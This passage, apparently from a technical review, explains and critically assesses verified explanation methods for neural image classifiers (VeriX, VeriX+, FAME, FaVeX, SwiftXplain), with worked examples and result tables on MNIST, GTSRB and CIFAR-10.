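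Wu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm on a nine-feature input with made-up verifier answers. They use $\ell_\infty$ and test the features in numerical order.

| Feature tested | Free features in the query | Verifier's answer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | holds | free |
| 2 | 1, 2 | holds | free |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | holds | free |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | counterexample | fix |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | counterexample | fix |
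| 6 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | holds | free |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | holds | free |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 | counterexample | fix |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7, 9 | holds | free |

The remaining features, $\{4, 5, 8\}$, form the explanation. The last successful query frees the other six features together, which proves the guarantee.

### A counterfactual from each failed query

A *counterfactual* is an input close to the original that gets a different prediction. Each failed query produces one. For instance, the counterexample for feature 5 may change only features 1, 2, 3 and 5. It must change feature 5, because the verifier has already proved that changing features 1, 2 and 3 alone never alters the class.

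Setting feature 5 back to its original value therefore restores the original class. The two inputs differ in one feature by at most $\epsilon$ and get different classes, so the decision boundary passes between them. By the same reasoning, each of the run's three counterfactuals changes a different feature of the explanation and leaves the other two alone, so all three are distinct.

The counterfactuals require no extra computation, but the verifier returns any counterexample it finds, which may not be the closest or most natural one. Wu and colleagues suggest that a suitable $\epsilon$ would ensure that the counterexamples come from the same distribution as the data. That is unlikely for images, because even a small ball contains mostly pixel noise that would not appear in real photographs or handwriting.

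### Why the traversal order matters

Suppose a classifier has two classes, and the original class scores 1.0 higher than the other. Moving one of four pixels by up to $\epsilon$ can reduce this lead by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.9, depending on the pixel, and the reductions add up. A group of pixels can be free together if their reductions total less than 1.0.

If the algorithm tests the least influential pixel first, it frees three pixels with a total of 0.9 and fixes only the last. If it tests the most influential pixel first, it frees that one but cannot free any others, so it fixes three. Both explanations are subset-minimal, but the second is three times as large.

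When there are two classes and the reductions in the original class's lead add up across pixels, freeing pixels from least to most influential always gives a smallest explanation, a fact that Boumazouza and colleagues also use. In a ReLU network, a pixel's influence depends on the other pixels' values, and with more than two classes the original class has a separate lead over each rival. The same order is then a sensible guess, but it isn't guaranteed to give a smallest explanation.

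VeriX estimates a pixel's influence from the drop in the network's confidence when that pixel alone changes:

$$\text{sensitivity}(i) = f_c(x) - f_c(x'),$$

where $f_c$ is the confidence in the predicted class $c$, and $x'$ is the image with pixel $i$ altered. *Deletion* sets the pixel to 0, and *reversal* replaces its value $x_i$ with the maximum value minus $x_i$. Wu and colleagues used deletion for traffic signs and reversal for handwritten digits, because most of a digit image is already black and deletion would leave those pixels unchanged. The algorithm then tests the pixels from least to most sensitive.

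VeriX tested the rule by computing 100 explanations with random orders for each of the first ten images in the MNIST test set. The sensitivity order almost always gave a smaller explanation, often by a wide margin.

### Sizes and times

Wu and colleagues then compared average explanation sizes and running times on MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs. The radius was 5% of the brightness range for digits and 0.5% for signs. VeriX had up to 300 seconds per query.

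| Method | Digits: pixels out of 784 | Digits: time | Signs: pixels out of 1,024 | Signs: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, sensitivity order | 180.6 | 175 s | 357.0 | 854 s |
| VeriX, random order | 294.2 | 157 s | 383.5 | 814 s |
| Anchors | 494.9 | 13 s | 557.7 | 26 s |
| LIME | 432.8 | 9 s | 452.9 | 8 s |

The sensitivity order shortened explanations by 39% for digits but only 7% for signs. One likely reason is that setting a pixel to 0 can change it by 200 times the 0.5% radius, so the result may reveal little about the pixel's influence inside the ball.

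The digit classifier is a deliberately simple fully connected network with two hidden layers of ten ReLUs each and 92% accuracy. The sign classifier is a convolutional network that distinguishes the ten most common of the dataset's 43 sign types with 94% accuracy. Its published structure lists no activation function for the convolutional layers, so it has only 20 ReLUs, no more than the largest network for which earlier work computed unrestricted explanations. VeriX advances on that work by handling larger images and more classes.

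A separate experiment at a radius of 3% shows how running time depends on the network. It includes the taxiing images described below.

| Images | Two layers of 10 ReLUs | Two layers of 30 ReLUs | Convolutional, 20 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 161 s | 616 s | 83 minutes |
| Taxiing | 115 s | 387 s | 147 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 675 s | 30 minutes | 216 minutes |

The convolutional networks took longest even though they had fewer ReLUs than the larger fully connected ones, probably because their convolutional layers add thousands of variables to every query.

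### Why background pixels appear in explanations

For traffic signs, the explanations mostly cover the sign itself, such as the arrow of "keep right" or the number on a speed limit, and leave the surroundings free. For digits, they also include many black pixels far from the pen strokes. Wu and colleagues explain this with a handwritten "2". White pixels along the left side could turn it into a "0", so the network has to take into account that those pixels are black. For a "1", they coloured each pixel in the explanation by the class of its counterfactual and found separate groups for "8", "5" and "2".

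This intuitive account does not fit the 5% radius, because a black pixel can brighten only to 5% of full brightness, which is too faint to fill in a missing stroke. Instead, the prediction changes because many faint changes add up.

A simpler reason is that a fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel. Every pixel can change by the same amount within the ball, so a background pixel with large weights can shift the scores as much as one in the middle of the digit. Wu and colleagues also saw less scattered explanations for digits when they used a convolutional network, which fits this reading because such a network applies the same small set of weights across the image.

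### What the comparison with Anchors measures

Anchors divides an image into segments and selects a few of them as the explanation, so its result depends on the segmentation. In one photograph of a "keep right" sign, strong background light caused it to select a segment that extends beyond the sign.

Wu and colleagues tested 100 anchors for each dataset by keeping the anchor's pixels and replacing the rest with pixels from other images. An anchor passed if the network's classification stayed the same under every replacement. With one replacement, the network classified a "keep right" sign as "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

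| Replacements per anchor | Digits: anchors that passed | Signs: anchors that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 52% | 23% |
| 500 | 40% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 15% |

The same comparison lists VeriX at 100%, but that figure comes from the proof, not from this test. The proof guarantees that no change of at most $\epsilon$ to the free pixels alters the class. Replacing the background with another image can change a pixel from black to white, far outside a 5% ball, so the two figures concern different changes and do not show that VeriX's explanations would survive a new background.

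The pass rates also don't show that Anchors failed at its own task, because its target precision is 0.95, not 1. An anchor with exactly that precision would pass all ten of ten independent replacements about 60% of the time and all 100 of 100 less than 1% of the time, and the observed rates are higher.

A fair comparison would apply the same tests to both kinds of explanation. One query per anchor would show whether its segments are sufficient within the 5% ball, and the replacement test could be applied to VeriX's explanations. The sizes of the explanations are also not directly comparable. VeriX fixes fewer pixels partly because its free pixels can change only slightly, while Anchors has to allow for entirely different backgrounds.

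### The taxiing network

The taxiing network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centre line of a taxiway, so that a controller can correct its position. It uses pictures from a camera on the right wing. Wu and colleagues cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose and reduced each picture to a greyscale image of 27 by 54 pixels. The network is fully connected, with hidden layers of 20 and 10 ReLUs and a single output in metres. Its average error on the test set is 0.82 metres.

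Wu and colleagues show explanations for six images at $\epsilon = 5\%$. Most of the fixed pixels lie along the centre line and the more distant line at the edge of the taxiway. In some images, the explanation also includes a region at the bottom middle that contains no line. They suggest this is because the network must detect the absence of the centre line as well as its presence. However, as with the digits, a 5% change is too small to add a line to dark tarmac.

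The explanation guarantees that the estimate shifts by at most $\delta$, but Wu and colleagues give no value for $\delta$. The guarantee would be strict at 0.1 metres but of little use to a pilot at 2 metres.

The guarantee also concerns the network's original estimate, not the aircraft's true position $y$. All that follows about the true position is that

$$|f(x') - y| \le |f(x) - y| + \delta.$$

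If the original estimate is wrong by 0.82 metres, the new one can be wrong by 0.82 metres plus $\delta$. The network is more accurate than average on the six published images, where its error is at most 0.20 metres.

### VeriX+: a better order and fewer queries

Three members of the group and a new co-author introduced a successor, VeriX+, in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024). VeriX+ keeps the definition but changes how the algorithm orders the pixels and searches through them.

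The new order takes the radius into account. For each pixel, the algorithm lets that pixel vary by up to $\epsilon$, holds the others fixed, and computes a lower bound on the score of the predicted class. It tests the pixels with the highest bounds first, because they can lower the score the least. Computing these bounds takes little time, as it needs no search and handles all pixels in parallel.

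The new search tests pixels in groups. It splits them into two halves and tries to free the whole first half with one query. If that fails, it splits that half again. It treats the second half the same way. For a given pixel order, this search produces the same explanation as one-by-one deletion, provided the verifier gives a definite answer to every query.

On the nine-feature example, the group search proceeds as follows.

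| Query | Features it tries to free | Already free | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none | counterexample |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | none | holds |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample |
| 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample |
| 5 | 5 | 1, 2, 3 | counterexample |
| 6 | 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | holds |
| 7 | 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | counterexample |
| 8 | 8 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | counterexample |
| 9 | 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | holds |

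This takes nine queries, the same number as deletion. The third query repeats the first, so the algorithm could skip it by storing the first answer. Group search saves queries only when long runs of pixels can be free. If every pixel of a 784-pixel image belonged to the explanation, group search would need well over 1,000 queries.

VeriX+ also makes a smaller change that speeds up each query. The verifier searches for a counterexample by comparing the predicted class with one rival class at a time, and VeriX+ starts with the rival that has the highest score. If changing the pixels can change the prediction, it can usually change it to this rival, and the verifier can then skip the remaining comparisons.

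Wu, Li and colleagues tested six networks on the first 100 test images of each dataset, leaving out images with no adversarial example in the ball. The third dataset, CIFAR-10, contains small photographs in ten classes, such as cats and aeroplanes. The radius was 5% for digits and 1% for the others. The table gives the average explanation size in pixels and the average time.

| Network | VeriX | VeriX+ |
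|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 187 pixels, 92 s | 180 pixels, 28 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 529 pixels, 615 s | 334 pixels, 150 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 pixels, 438 s | 466 pixels, 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

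The explanations are smaller entirely because of the new order, and most of the time saved comes from group search. On the convolutional digit network, group search alone cut the average time from 399 seconds to 46.

VeriX+ can also use a version of QuickXplain, which tries to free the second half of a group when it cannot free the first. With the old order, this reduced explanations for the convolutional sign network from 569 to 506 pixels. With the new order, it saved an average of less than one pixel on every network and took longer, so QuickXplain helps little when the order is already good.

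Explanations for digits hardly shrank, and Wu, Li and colleagues suspect that the original ones were already close to the smallest possible. Later results make this doubtful as a general rule. De Palma and colleagues compared the traversal orders using the same search algorithm and verifier, so only the order could affect explanation size. Their own order ranks pixels by the bound on the gap between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score, rather than the bound on the predicted class's score alone.

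| Network and radius | VeriX order | VeriX+ order | Lead-based order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 20 ReLUs, 0.1 | 91 | 72 | 71 |
| Digits, 100 ReLUs, 0.2 | 94 | 77 | 83 |
| Signs, 20 ReLUs, 0.05 | 737 | 357 | 352 |
| Signs, 100 ReLUs, 0.1 | 852 | 290 | 287 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 ReLUs, 2/255 | 311 | 223 | 204 |

The last column shows the better of two versions of the VeriX+ order, which differ in how they compute the bounds. On these digit networks, explanations were about a fifth shorter with the VeriX+ order than with the VeriX order.

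The predicted class's lead over its rival is a more logical quantity to rank pixels by than the predicted class's score alone. Suppose one pixel can lower both classes' scores by 0.5, while another can only raise the rival's score by 0.3. The first pixel leaves the lead unchanged and the second reduces it, but VeriX+ tests the second first because it never lowers the predicted class's score. In practice the difference is small, and on one digit network the lead-based order gave larger explanations.

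### Explanation size as a warning signal

Wu, Li and colleagues noticed that explanations tend to be larger when the network is wrong. On their fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. For images altered to fool a classifier, the averages were 466 and 562.

The four-pixel example shows why this might happen. The algorithm could free three pixels with a lead of 1.0, but with a lead of 0.4 it could free only the least influential one and had to fix the other three. A large explanation can therefore mean that the network barely preferred the class it chose, and such predictions are often wrong.

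The VeriX paper also tested whether explanation size could help detect incorrect predictions. For each of two datasets, digits and traffic signs, it took 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions and trained a simple classifier on 700 of them, using only the explanation size and the network's highest confidence value as inputs. On the other 300, the classifier told correct from incorrect predictions with 82% accuracy for digits and 73% for traffic signs.

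A detector would do worse in normal use, where errors are rare. The fully connected digit network is wrong on about 6% of images, so if the detector were 82% accurate on both correct and incorrect predictions, fewer than a quarter of its warnings would be for real errors.

Explanation size worked better for spotting images unlike the training data. Wu, Li and colleagues gave the convolutional digit network 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, with the photographs and signs cropped and converted to greyscale. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image has a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit. Explanation size scored 93% for CIFAR-10 and 98% for traffic signs, both higher than the scores for the network's highest confidence value.

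Photographs are very different from handwritten digits, however, so this is an easy test. Computing an explanation for this network also takes 42 seconds on average, while the confidence value comes with the prediction.

Explanations also shrank when Wu, Li and colleagues trained the network on adversarial examples. For correctly classified images, the average explanation fell from 177 to 128 pixels, and the share of images with no adversarial example in the ball rose from 4% to 52%. The averages exclude images with no adversarial example, whose explanations are empty, so they understate the effect of the training.

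### Faster exact explanations in 2025 and 2026

Two later methods reduce the time further and still return subset-minimal explanations, provided the verifier settles every query. FaVeX, by De Palma and colleagues, speeds up the search for counterexamples. When a search ends, FaVeX keeps the point that came closest to changing the class. It starts the next query's search from that point and varies only the newly freed pixel.

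On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, testing pixels one by one took 688 seconds on average. The group search from VeriX+ took 477 seconds and FaVeX took 30, with the same average explanation size of 287 pixels. Most of the speedup came from the new counterexample search, which cut the time from 275 seconds to 55 when added to an intermediate version.

FAME, by Boumazouza and colleagues, discards pixels in batches. It does not guarantee exact minimality by itself, so they then run VeriX+ on the remaining pixels. The table compares this combination with VeriX+ alone, at a radius of 5% for digits and 1% for signs.

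| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 pixels, 14 s | 224 pixels, 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 pixels, 57 s | 114 pixels, 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 pixels, 56 s | 333 pixels, 9 s |
| Signs, convolutional | 338 pixels, 185 s | 322 pixels, 138 s |

Boumazouza and colleagues describe FAME's explanations as consistently smaller, but they were 6% larger on the fully connected sign network. Both results are compatible with minimality. Discarding a batch of pixels at the start commits the algorithm to leaving them free, as an early place in the traversal order does, so it can lead to a different subset-minimal explanation.

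## What happens when the verifier cannot settle every query?

The deletion algorithm needs a definite answer for every feature, but a verifier can run out of time, and one that only computes bounds can stop without one. If the algorithm treats a missing answer as a counterexample, the explanation stays sufficient but may not be minimal. Treating it as a proof instead could make the explanation insufficient.

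### Treating "unknown" as a counterexample

If the algorithm keeps a feature fixed whenever the verifier fails to prove that it can be free, an "unknown" leaves the set of fixed features unchanged, so the set stays sufficient after every step. Wu and colleagues prove for VeriX that sufficiency requires only a sound verifier, while minimality requires one that is also complete.

Even then, part of the minimality guarantee survives. Let the final set $S$ consist of the features $K$, which the algorithm kept because of a genuine counterexample, and the features $U$, which it kept because of an "unknown". By the earlier argument for minimality, $S \setminus \{j\}$ is not sufficient for any $j$ in $K$, so every sufficient subset of $S$ must contain all of $K$. Any abductive explanation $E$ inside $S$ therefore satisfies

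$$|K| \le |E| \le |K| + |U|.$$

If 190 of 200 fixed features have a counterexample, at most ten are superfluous, and a second run with a longer time limit needs to retest only the other ten. The same reasoning applies to an interrupted run, because the untested features count as part of $U$.

Sufficiency alone is a weak achievement, however. A verifier that answered "unknown" to everything would produce the entire input.

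### Treating a failed attack as a proof

An attack is a fast search for adversarial examples, for instance by following the network's gradient or trying random points. It can find a counterexample but can't show that there is none.

Suppose the algorithm frees feature $i$ because an attack found no counterexample, although one exists. That counterexample agrees with $v$ on every feature still fixed. Later steps only remove features from the fixed set, so the counterexample also agrees with $v$ on the final set. A single such mistake therefore makes the final set insufficient.

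The three-feature classifier shows how easily this can happen. Under $\ell_\infty$ with radius 0.55, its only abductive explanation is $\{1\}$. With features 2 and 3 fixed, $x_1$ can take any value from 0.45 to 1.55, and the class changes only below 0.5, which is about 4.5% of that range. An attack that tries 20 random values has about a 39% chance of missing this part. If it does, the algorithm frees feature 1, and the point $(0.45, 1, 1)$ then violates the guarantee whichever other features stay fixed.

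*Explaining, Fast and Slow* checks how often this kind of evidence misleads. It applies a verifier to the sets that two methods without proofs, Anchors and SIS, return for 100 images.

| Method | Digits: sufficient | CIFAR-10: sufficient | Traffic signs: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| SIS | 22% | 0% | 6% |

The VeriX comparison lacked this test of Anchors. Dropping the proof doesn't always save time either, since SIS took 323 seconds per digit while the paper's verified method took 122.

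### Bounds in place of a complete search

To measure the drawbacks of an incomplete verifier, Wu and colleagues ran VeriX with DeepPoly, which passes linear bounds through the network once and never splits a ReLU into cases. They used a radius of 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Images and order | Complete search | Bounds only |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, sensitivity order | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 330.8 pixels, 106 s |
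| Digits, random order | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 467.4 pixels, 100 s |
| Signs, sensitivity order | 357.0 pixels, 854 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Signs, random order | 383.5 pixels, 814 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

With the sensitivity order, explanations for digits grew by 83% and took 39% less time. Explanations for signs grew by only 8% and took no less time.

Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the two radii. In a small ball, most ReLUs stay linear and the bounds are nearly exact. The two-ReLU network from the discussion of triangles, whose logit difference is always 0.3, shows where the bounds give out. Around the input $(0.9, 0.9)$, the ReLUs become ambiguous at radius 0.4. From there on, triangles without splitting give the lower bound

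$$0.3 - \frac{a}{1 + a}, \qquad a = 2\epsilon - 0.8,$$

where $a$ is how far $z$ can fall below zero. The bound stays positive up to a radius of about 0.61. Beyond that, only splitting can prove that the class is constant.

The radius also explains the running times. When the bounds settle a query, a complete verifier doesn't need to search, so both methods do about the same amount of computation. But the two experiments also differ in their images and networks, so they don't isolate the effect of the radius. The number of ReLUs can't explain the difference in running times, though, since both networks have 20.

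Bound propagation made it possible to compute explanations for much larger networks. At a radius of 3%, VeriX with DeepPoly took 31 minutes per explanation on a digit network with 50,960 ReLUs and about 2.4 hours on a traffic-sign network with 106,416. Wu and colleagues published example images for the digit network but no average explanation sizes for either network. Because bound propagation does not find counterexamples, every fixed pixel in these explanations belongs to $U$, and none has been shown to be necessary.

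### How FAME frees many features at once

Testing features one by one is slow even with fast bounds. Boumazouza and colleagues' algorithm can instead fix several features at once if each has a counterexample, because a counterexample remains valid when more features become free. It cannot free several features at once merely because each is proved safe to free alone. In the earlier example, the lead is 1.0 and four pixels can reduce it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Each pixel can be free alone, but all four together can reduce the lead by 1.8 and change the class.

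FAME therefore needs a test for a whole set of features. It uses CROWN, a bound-propagation method, to compute a linear function for each rival class $i$ that limits how far its score can rise above the score of the predicted class $c$:

$$f_i(x') - f_c(x') \le W^i \cdot x' + w^i \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ in the region.}$$

Let $b^i$ be the value of this bound at the original input $v$. Freeing feature $j$ can raise it by at most some amount $c_{ij}$, which is $\epsilon\,|W^i_j|$ when the pixel can move by $\epsilon$ in both directions. The *batch certificate* for a set $A$ of free features is

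$$\Phi(A) = \max_{i \neq c}\Big(b^i + \sum_{j \in A} c_{ij}\Big).$$

If $\Phi(A)$ is negative, no other class can tie with or overtake the predicted class, however the features in $A$ vary together, so the remaining features form a sufficient set. Boumazouza and colleagues also accept a value of exactly 0, which allows a tie.

Finding the largest such set is a knapsack problem. Each rival class has a budget of $-b^i$, and each free feature uses up part of every budget. With more than two classes, the problem is NP-hard, so FAME uses a greedy rule. It computes what share of each budget a feature would use and picks the feature whose largest share is smallest.

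| Feature | Cost to budget 1 | Cost to budget 2 | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

The rule frees feature 3 and then feature 1, which brings the two total costs to 5 and 11. Feature 2 stays fixed because freeing it would raise the first total to 12, above its budget of 10. On image networks, this rule came within about nine pixels of an exact solver in a single round and ran 9 to 12 times faster.

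### A region that shrinks as features become free

The linear bounds hold only over the region for which CROWN computes them, and they can be useless when every pixel varies in that region. If some $b^i$ is positive, the certificate fails even for the empty set of free features, although the network gives class $c$ at the original input.

FAME avoids this by limiting how many features can change at once. Its region $\Omega^m$ contains the inputs within $\epsilon$ of $v$ that differ from $v$ in at most $m$ features. If each of 784 pixels can shift a ReLU's input by up to 0.01, the input can shift by up to 7.84 when all of them vary, but only by up to 0.5 when at most 50 vary. Bounds for $\Omega^m$ are valid for any batch of at most $m$ features, because every input within $\epsilon$ of $v$ that changes only those features lies in the region.

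The algorithm tries different values of $m$ and keeps the largest batch it can certify. It then computes new bounds for a region where the freed features and at most $m$ others can vary, and looks for another batch. The certificate must also count the features freed in earlier rounds, since they can still vary. The published pseudocode leaves this implicit. When no batch is left, FAME tests the remaining features one at a time with the same kind of bounds, and stops when these bounds cannot certify any more features as free.

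### How far FAME's explanations are from minimal

To measure the gap, Boumazouza and colleagues run a quick gradient attack for each feature still fixed, letting it vary together with the free ones. If the attack succeeds, the feature must stay fixed. The features whose attacks fail serve as $U$ in the argument above, so their number is an upper bound on how many are superfluous. A final run of VeriX+ with the complete verifier Marabou then tests them.

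The main experiment used 100 images per dataset, excluding those with no adversarial example in the ball. The radius was 5% for digits and 1% for traffic signs. The last column of the table is the difference between FAME's average explanation size before and after the exact run.

| Network | After one batch | After repeated batches | Unsettled by attacks | Removed by the exact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
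| Digits, fully connected | 448 pixels, 0.4 s | 225 pixels, 9 s | 44 | 0.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 190 pixels, 0.5 s | 122 pixels, 6 s | 104 | 8.6 |
| Signs, fully connected | 243 pixels, 1 s | 333 pixels, 5 s | 12 | 0.1 |
| Signs, convolutional | 379 pixels, 1.4 s | 322 pixels, 7 s | 220 | 0 |

The upper bound from attacks was far too pessimistic, since it allowed for 220 superfluous pixels on the convolutional sign network and the exact run removed none. FAME's explanations were therefore already almost minimal, provided that Marabou settled its queries. On that network, FAME took 7 seconds to produce a 322-pixel explanation, while VeriX+ alone took 185 seconds to produce one with 338 pixels.

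The fully connected sign network is an exception that the paper does not explain. One batch left 243 pixels fixed, but repeated batches left 333, although further rounds should only free more pixels.

Boumazouza and colleagues describe these networks as medium to large, but each has only 20 ReLUs according to its published structure. The evidence for scaling comes from a separate test on ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 classifier with five convolutional and two linear layers, at a radius of 2/255. VeriX+ with Marabou always ran out of time or memory on this test. One batch freed an average of 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels, and repeated batches freed 476 in about 32 minutes on a data-centre GPU.

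However, the paper reports an average of only 241 free pixels for the full pipeline, even though its last step is supposed to free more. The paper mentions "final safety checks" but does not state whether they reversed some earlier decisions. If they did, the earlier figure included pixels without a valid proof. The lower figure is safer, and it means the average explanation fixes 783 pixels, or 76% of the image.

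### Explaining a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* shrinks the network instead. Neurons that behave alike over the region, such as those whose outputs all stay close to 1, contribute almost constant amounts to the next layer. The method removes them and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer's bias. For example, if a removed neuron has an output between 0.98 and 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, the method adds the interval from 1.96 to 2 to the bias.

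The smaller, *abstract* network $f'$ therefore returns a range of scores for each class instead of a single number, and the original network's score always lies in that range. A set is sufficient for $f'$ if the lowest possible score of class $c$ is at least the highest possible score of every rival $j$. It is then sufficient for the original network $f$ too, because for every permitted input $x'$

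$$f_c(x') \;\ge\; \min f'_c(x') \;\ge\; \max f'_j(x') \;\ge\; f_j(x').$$

The first and last steps hold because the ranges contain the true scores, and the middle step is what was proved on the smaller network. As with FAME, requiring a strict inequality would exclude ties.

The converse fails because merging neurons widens the ranges. The paper illustrates this with a simplified merging of neurons in a small network that has three inputs between 0 and 1 and predicts class 2.

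| Fixed features | Network | Scores of class 1 | Scores of class 2 | Proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3} | original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | yes |
| {2, 3} | three neurons merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | yes |
| {3} | three neurons merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | no |
| {3} | only two neurons merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | yes |

On the smallest network, feature 3 alone is enough, although $\{2, 3\}$ looks minimal. Splitting one neuron off again narrows the ranges enough to prove this.

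*Refinement* applies this step systematically. To test a feature, the algorithm first queries the abstract network. If the proof succeeds, the feature becomes free. If it fails, the algorithm runs the original network on the counterexample. If the original network's class also changes, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise the counterexample is an artefact of the merging, so the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, if necessary until it has restored the original network.

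In principle, this recovers the same explanation that ordinary deletion finds with the same traversal order, but in practice it also requires the verifier to settle the hardest queries on the original network. The published method propagates sets through the layers to enclose the network's outputs, and this enclosure can be too loose to prove a true result. If the verifier finds neither a proof nor a genuine counterexample, the feature belongs to $U$ here as well.

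Refinement cut the average time per explanation by 41% for digits (from 208 to 122 seconds), 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for traffic signs, though an explanation for signs still took 2.8 hours. The gain is clearest when the time limit is reached. The next table gives the average number of fixed features at limits of 100 seconds for digits, 1,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for signs.

| Method | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Signs |
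|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on the original network | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Abstraction with refinement | 204 | 308 | 231 |

All these sets are sufficient, but the larger ones mostly contain features the algorithm had no time to test. Using a single abstract network without refinement produces larger explanations. With 10% of the neurons, the digit explanations had 507 pixels because the ranges were too wide. With 90%, they had 373 because each query took too long. The best fixed setting, 50%, gave 286. Refinement produces smaller explanations because it uses a small network while few features are free and a larger one only when a query requires it.

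### More processors instead of weaker proofs

SwiftXplain, the parallel dichotomic search by Izza and colleagues, keeps the complete verifier. Near the end of a run, it switches to a check based on the same asymmetry that FAME uses. It tests up to 60 features in parallel, trying to free each one on its own. If every query returns a counterexample, all of these features are necessary and the algorithm fixes them at once. If some queries return proofs, it frees only one feature, because features that can each be freed alone may not all be freed together.

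If the verifier, MN-BaB, settles every query, each decision rests on a proof or a genuine counterexample, so the explanation is exactly minimal. On the large traffic-sign network, each round of queries took about 96 seconds. At that rate, 1,024 consecutive queries would take more than 27 hours, which explains why plain deletion timed out while SwiftXplain finished in 74 minutes.

The extra hardware helped less on smaller networks. Using 60 processor cores instead of two cut the average time from 63 to 12 seconds on the fully connected sign network, but only from 151 to 137 seconds on the larger fully connected digit network.

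### How large a network can be today

Marques-Silva says that computing a restricted explanation is as hard as deciding adversarial robustness, apart from the number of features. Exact explanations are therefore limited to the models that complete verifiers can handle, and every pixel adds computation. These are among the largest published cases.

| Guarantee | Network | Radius | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
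| Minimal | signs, 100 ReLUs (FaVeX) | 10% | 30 seconds |
| Minimal | signs, about 95,000 neurons (SwiftXplain) | chosen for the network | 74 minutes on up to 60 cores |
| Sufficient | signs, 106,416 ReLUs (VeriX with bounds) | 3% | 2.4 hours |
| Sufficient | image classifier, 230,000 ReLUs (FaVeX) | chosen for the network | up to about 7 hours |

The two "minimal" rows are hard to reconcile with De Palma and colleagues' statement that earlier methods prove minimality only for 20 to 60 ReLUs. Small radii may explain part of the discrepancy. Izza and colleagues used radii as low as 0.003 on digits, where most ReLUs in a large network can be linear. Izza and colleagues also don't report how many queries, if any, MN-BaB left unsettled. Exact minimality therefore looks dependable up to about 100 ReLUs at radii of several percent. It is plausible for tens of thousands of neurons at small radii,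 but the evidence is one set of experiments with 25 images per network.

Explanations that are sufficient but not proven minimal are available for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but their quality is much less certain. None of the fixed pixels in the last two rows has a counterexample, so much shorter explanations may exist. FAME's attack step would narrow this down with little computation, since each successful attack proves that one more pixel has to stay fixed.

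## What does each guarantee certify, and what does it leave out?

An unrestricted explanation guarantees the class of every input that shares the fixed values, while a distance-restricted explanation guarantees it only for those inputs that also lie inside the ball. For the three-feature classifier under $\ell_\infty$ with radius 1, $\{1\}$ is sufficient, so every point with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 2 gets class 1. The point $(1, 3, 3)$ also has $x_1 = 1$, but it lies outside the ball and gets class 0, because $4 \cdot 1$ is less than $3 + 3$.

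### Which inputs each guarantee covers

With the same features fixed, the unrestricted guarantee covers at least as many inputs as the restricted one. But the two definitions usually lead to different sets of fixed features. The only unrestricted explanation of $(1, 1, 1)$ is $\{1, 2, 3\}$, which fixes all three features and so covers only $(1, 1, 1)$ itself, while the restricted explanation $\{1\}$ covers a whole square.

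The admission classifier is a less extreme case. Without a distance restriction, the explanation fixes work experience and grades and covers four applicants. Under $\ell_0$ with radius 1, the explanation is empty and covers five: the original applicant and the four who differ in one answer. Three applicants are covered by both. The restricted explanation also covers an applicant who lacks only good grades, which the unrestricted one does not, while the unrestricted one also covers an applicant with "no" on both first-time application and exam.

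The table lists what one can infer from one kind of guarantee about the other.

| Known | Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ is sufficient without a restriction | $X$ is sufficient at every radius | yes |
| $X$ is sufficient at radius $\epsilon$ | $X$ is sufficient without a restriction | no: $\{1\}$ fails at $(1,3,3)$ |
| $X$ is an unrestricted explanation | $X$ is an explanation at radius $\epsilon$ | no: $\{1,2,3\}$ has superfluous features at radius 1 |
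| $X$ is an unrestricted explanation | $X$ contains an explanation at radius $\epsilon$ | yes |
| $X$ is an explanation at radius $\epsilon$ | some unrestricted explanation contains $X$ | no |
| Changing only $Y$ can alter the class within $\epsilon$ | changing only $Y$ can alter it without a restriction | yes |

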